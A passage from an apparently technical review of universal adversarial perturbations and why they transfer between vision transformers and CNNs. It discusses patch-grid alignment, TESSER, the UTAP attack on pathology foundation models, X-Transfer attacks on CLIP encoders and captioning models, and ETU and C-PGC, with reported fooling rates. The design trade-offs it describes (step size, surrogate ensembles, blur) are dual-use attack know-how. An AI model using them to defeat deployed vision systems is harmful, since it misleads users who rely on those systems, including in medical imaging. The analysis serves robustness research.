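| Ordinary attack with momentum | 64.8% | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | 78.9% | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| TESSER | 92.6% | 67.4% | 58.8% |

The ordinary attack fooled the transformers with overlapping windows only slightly more often than the CNNs, but it fooled those with the same kind of patches as the surrogate about twice as often. TNT, which divides each patch into smaller blocks, fell between the two groups of transformers, with a fooling rate of 50.2%. Better attacks raised all the rates but didn't change the order.

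This is the best evidence that sharing a grid helps an attack transfer, but it concerns image-specific perturbations, and the groups differ in more than their grids. PiT, Visformer and LeViT also reduce the number of positions from stage to stage, as CNNs do, while ViT-B/16 doesn't.

The paper's averages somewhat overstate TESSER's gain over the best earlier attack. For transformer targets, TESSER's averages include the surrogate itself, on which the attack always succeeds, while the earlier attacks' averages exclude it. With the surrogate excluded from the targets, TESSER's success rate averages 85.0% across the four choices of surrogate, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier attack. On CNN targets, the averages are 74.4% and 67.6%.

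### What smoothing does to a tile boundary

The blur in TESSER should remove tile boundaries, because they are sharp edges. Guesmi and Shafique argue that fine, high-frequency noise tends to exploit details of the surrogate and that smoother perturbations transfer better.

Their blur is very mild, however, and the grid would survive it with slightly softer edges. The blur covers 3 × 3 pixels with a standard deviation of half a pixel, so along a row each pixel keeps 79% of its own value and takes about 11% from each neighbour. A jump between two flat tiles is therefore still 79% as large across the boundary. Among the grid frequencies, a wave with 14 cycles across the image keeps 98% of its strength and one with 112 cycles keeps 57%.

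With the blur, a pixel beside a patch boundary also gets a small share of its gradient from the token on the other side, as it would if the patches overlapped by a pixel. But most attacks use only the sign of the gradient, and this small share can flip the sign only where the gradient from the pixel's own token is weak.

Guesmi and Shafique found that high frequencies made up about 52% to 55% of their perturbations' spectra without the blur and 45% to 47% with it. They separated high from low frequencies with a circular mask, but grid frequencies lie on both sides of such a mask, so the drop doesn't show whether the tile boundaries became weaker. Their main test of the attack's components varies the gradient rescaling rather than the blur, so the blur's own contribution to transfer is also unclear.

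### A visible grid in pathology models

The clearest case of a UAP that transfers well and still shows a grid comes from medical imaging. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven ViTs that other groups had trained on large collections of microscope images of tissue. Each ViT turns an image into a list of features, and a small classifier uses them to predict the tissue type.

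The attack, called UTAP, searches for one pattern that makes the features of perturbed images as different as possible from those of clean images. It allows changes of up to 20 grey levels, twice the usual limit. Wang and colleagues computed a pattern on one model, UNI2-h, and tested it on unseen images of nine tissue types.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the pattern from UNI2-h |
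|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

UNI2-h's own accuracy fell to 12.3%, close to the 11.1% expected from random guessing among nine equally common classes. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on any of the models, so the damage depends on the structure of the pattern. On a separate collection of tumour images, the same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20%.

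The patterns often showed a visible grid. Wang and colleagues attribute the grid to the patch embedding and say the perturbation aligns with the boundaries between tokens. Their explanation agrees with the derivation from the shared embedding, and their results extend the observation to models trained on different data and by a different method than those Benz and colleagues studied. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the explanation, for example by comparing patterns from models with different patch sizes.

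Perturbations with a grid can evidently transfer strongly between ViTs. It is harder to tell whether the grid helps, because some of the models may have the same one. Wang and colleagues give 14-pixel patches as the default for the models they attack, but they don't list each model's patch size. If Virchow2 has the same patch size as UNI2-h, the tiles fit its grid exactly. The models also all learned from tissue images, mostly without labels, and Wang and colleagues believe that they have converged on similar ways of representing tissue. A shared grid would be a simpler explanation for part of the transfer, but their results don't show how much each contributes.

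UTAP also uses later versions of the two techniques from 2022, dropping attention gradients and masking random parts of the input. When Wang and colleagues left both out, the attack became stronger on the surrogate but transferred less well. They didn't test the two separately in this comparison, so either could be responsible. They attribute the result to the attack exploiting attention patterns peculiar to the surrogate, whereas with the techniques in place it has to disturb the features of individual patches. If so, changes that improve transfer between ViTs should preserve the grid or even strengthen it.

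Step size involved a similar trade-off. Larger steps drove more pixels to the limits of the budget and kept strengthening the attack on UNI2-h, but the attack was most effective on the other models at an intermediate step size. A pattern with more contrast therefore does not necessarily transfer further, even if its tiles are easier to see.

Wang and colleagues tested no CNN. They expect that the attack would work on CNNs with minor changes, but leave this to future work.

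### Several grids at once

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on many surrogate models. In the pathology study, using more models spread the damage more evenly across models outside the set, but weakened the attack on those inside it. Wang and colleagues suggest that conflicting gradients keep the pattern from becoming specialised to any one model.

If the surrogates have different patch sizes, the conflict should extend to the grid. *X-Transfer Attacks* uses the image encoders of CLIP models as surrogates, and the smallest of its three sets contains eight CNNs and eight ViTs whose patches are 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. No line inside a 224-pixel image is a patch boundary for all three widths. A tile that suits one group of ViTs is therefore misaligned for the others, and no position is better than another for the CNNs.

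The attack uses only some of the encoders at each step, giving priority to those that the current perturbation fools least. Averaged over eight sets of images, the UAPs with a budget of 12/255 reduced the accuracy of nine other CLIP encoders as follows.

| Surrogates available | Average relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

Most of the gain comes from using a varied set of encoders rather than from how they are selected. Picking at random from the set of 16 still gave 66.9%.

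As the number of surrogates grew, the building-like and text-like shapes in the UAPs became clearer. The paper doesn't describe a grid in these UAPs. This would be expected if averaging over several grids weakens each one, but it isn't proof. Façades consist of straight lines and repeated rectangles, so an observer could easily mistake the remains of a grid for part of a building.

The shapes also depend on the surrogates' training data. When the surrogates were four CLIP encoders adapted to aerial photographs, the UAPs looked like aerial photographs. The images used to compute the perturbation didn't seem to matter. We therefore can't draw conclusions about architecture directly from how a UAP looks, especially for large pretrained models.

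A UAP's appearance also doesn't show what the model detects in it. With the building-like UAP added, one CLIP encoder labelled 30.7% of a set of photographs of places "cheese factory" and 99.2% of a set of small everyday images "ray", the fish.

Some of the results suggest that transfer doesn't require a matching grid. The UAPs are 224 pixels wide, and the researchers stretched them to fit models with larger inputs. One of these is BLIP2, a captioning model that takes images 364 pixels wide and has an encoder with 14-pixel patches. After stretching, tiles of 14, 16 or 32 pixels would be 22.75, 26 or 52 pixels wide. None of these widths is a multiple of 14, so any grid left in the UAP couldn't have matched BLIP2's patches. The strongest UAP still lowered BLIP2's caption score on one dataset by 64.1%, compared with 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, a captioning model for which the UAP didn't need stretching.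 The two models differ in many other ways, so the larger drop doesn't mean that misalignment helps.

The same paper tested two older attacks with a single CLIP model as the surrogate. The average loss of accuracy over the nine encoders was about 50% when the surrogate was a ViT with 16-pixel patches, and about 25% when it was a ResNet. Seven of the nine encoders are ViTs, and five of those have patches 14 or 32 pixels wide. The averages include the surrogate ViT and two CNNs, so they overstate how well the attacks work on ViTs with other grids, but they still make it unlikely that a different patch width gives a ViT complete protection.

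### CLIP models with and without patches

CLIP is useful for comparing architectures because its developers released both ViT and CNN encoders trained in the same way. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured transfer between two of these encoders in *One Perturbation is Enough*. The task was to find the right caption for an image, and an attack succeeded if it made the model fail on an image it had previously matched correctly. The perturbation budget was 12/255.

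| Attack | Surrogate and target | Flickr30K | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETU | ViT to CNN | 57.5% | 82.1% |
| ETU | CNN to ViT | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| C-PGC | ViT to CNN | 66.1% | 81.6% |
| C-PGC | CNN to ViT | 40.9% | 66.0% |

ETU, another group's attack, gives the cleaner comparison because it changes only the image. Its UAPs transferred more than twice as well from the ViT to the CNN as in the other direction. The asymmetry seen in ordinary classifiers therefore also appears between two models with the same kind of training, so differences in training data are a less likely cause.

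Fang and colleagues' C-PGC attack narrows the gap. It uses a generator network to produce the perturbation and also replaces one word in each caption. The replaced word doesn't pass through a patch embedding or a convolution, so some of the extra success against the ViT may be unrelated to how the model processes images.

Shared training also seems to help the perturbation transfer to the CNN. On Flickr30K, ETU's UAPs from four other vision-language models fooled CLIP's CNN on 31.6% to 36.1% of images, compared with 57.5% for the UAP from CLIP's own ViT. At least three of those four models also use a ViT to encode images. ViT surrogates can therefore differ in how well they attack the same CNN, depending on what else they have in common with it.
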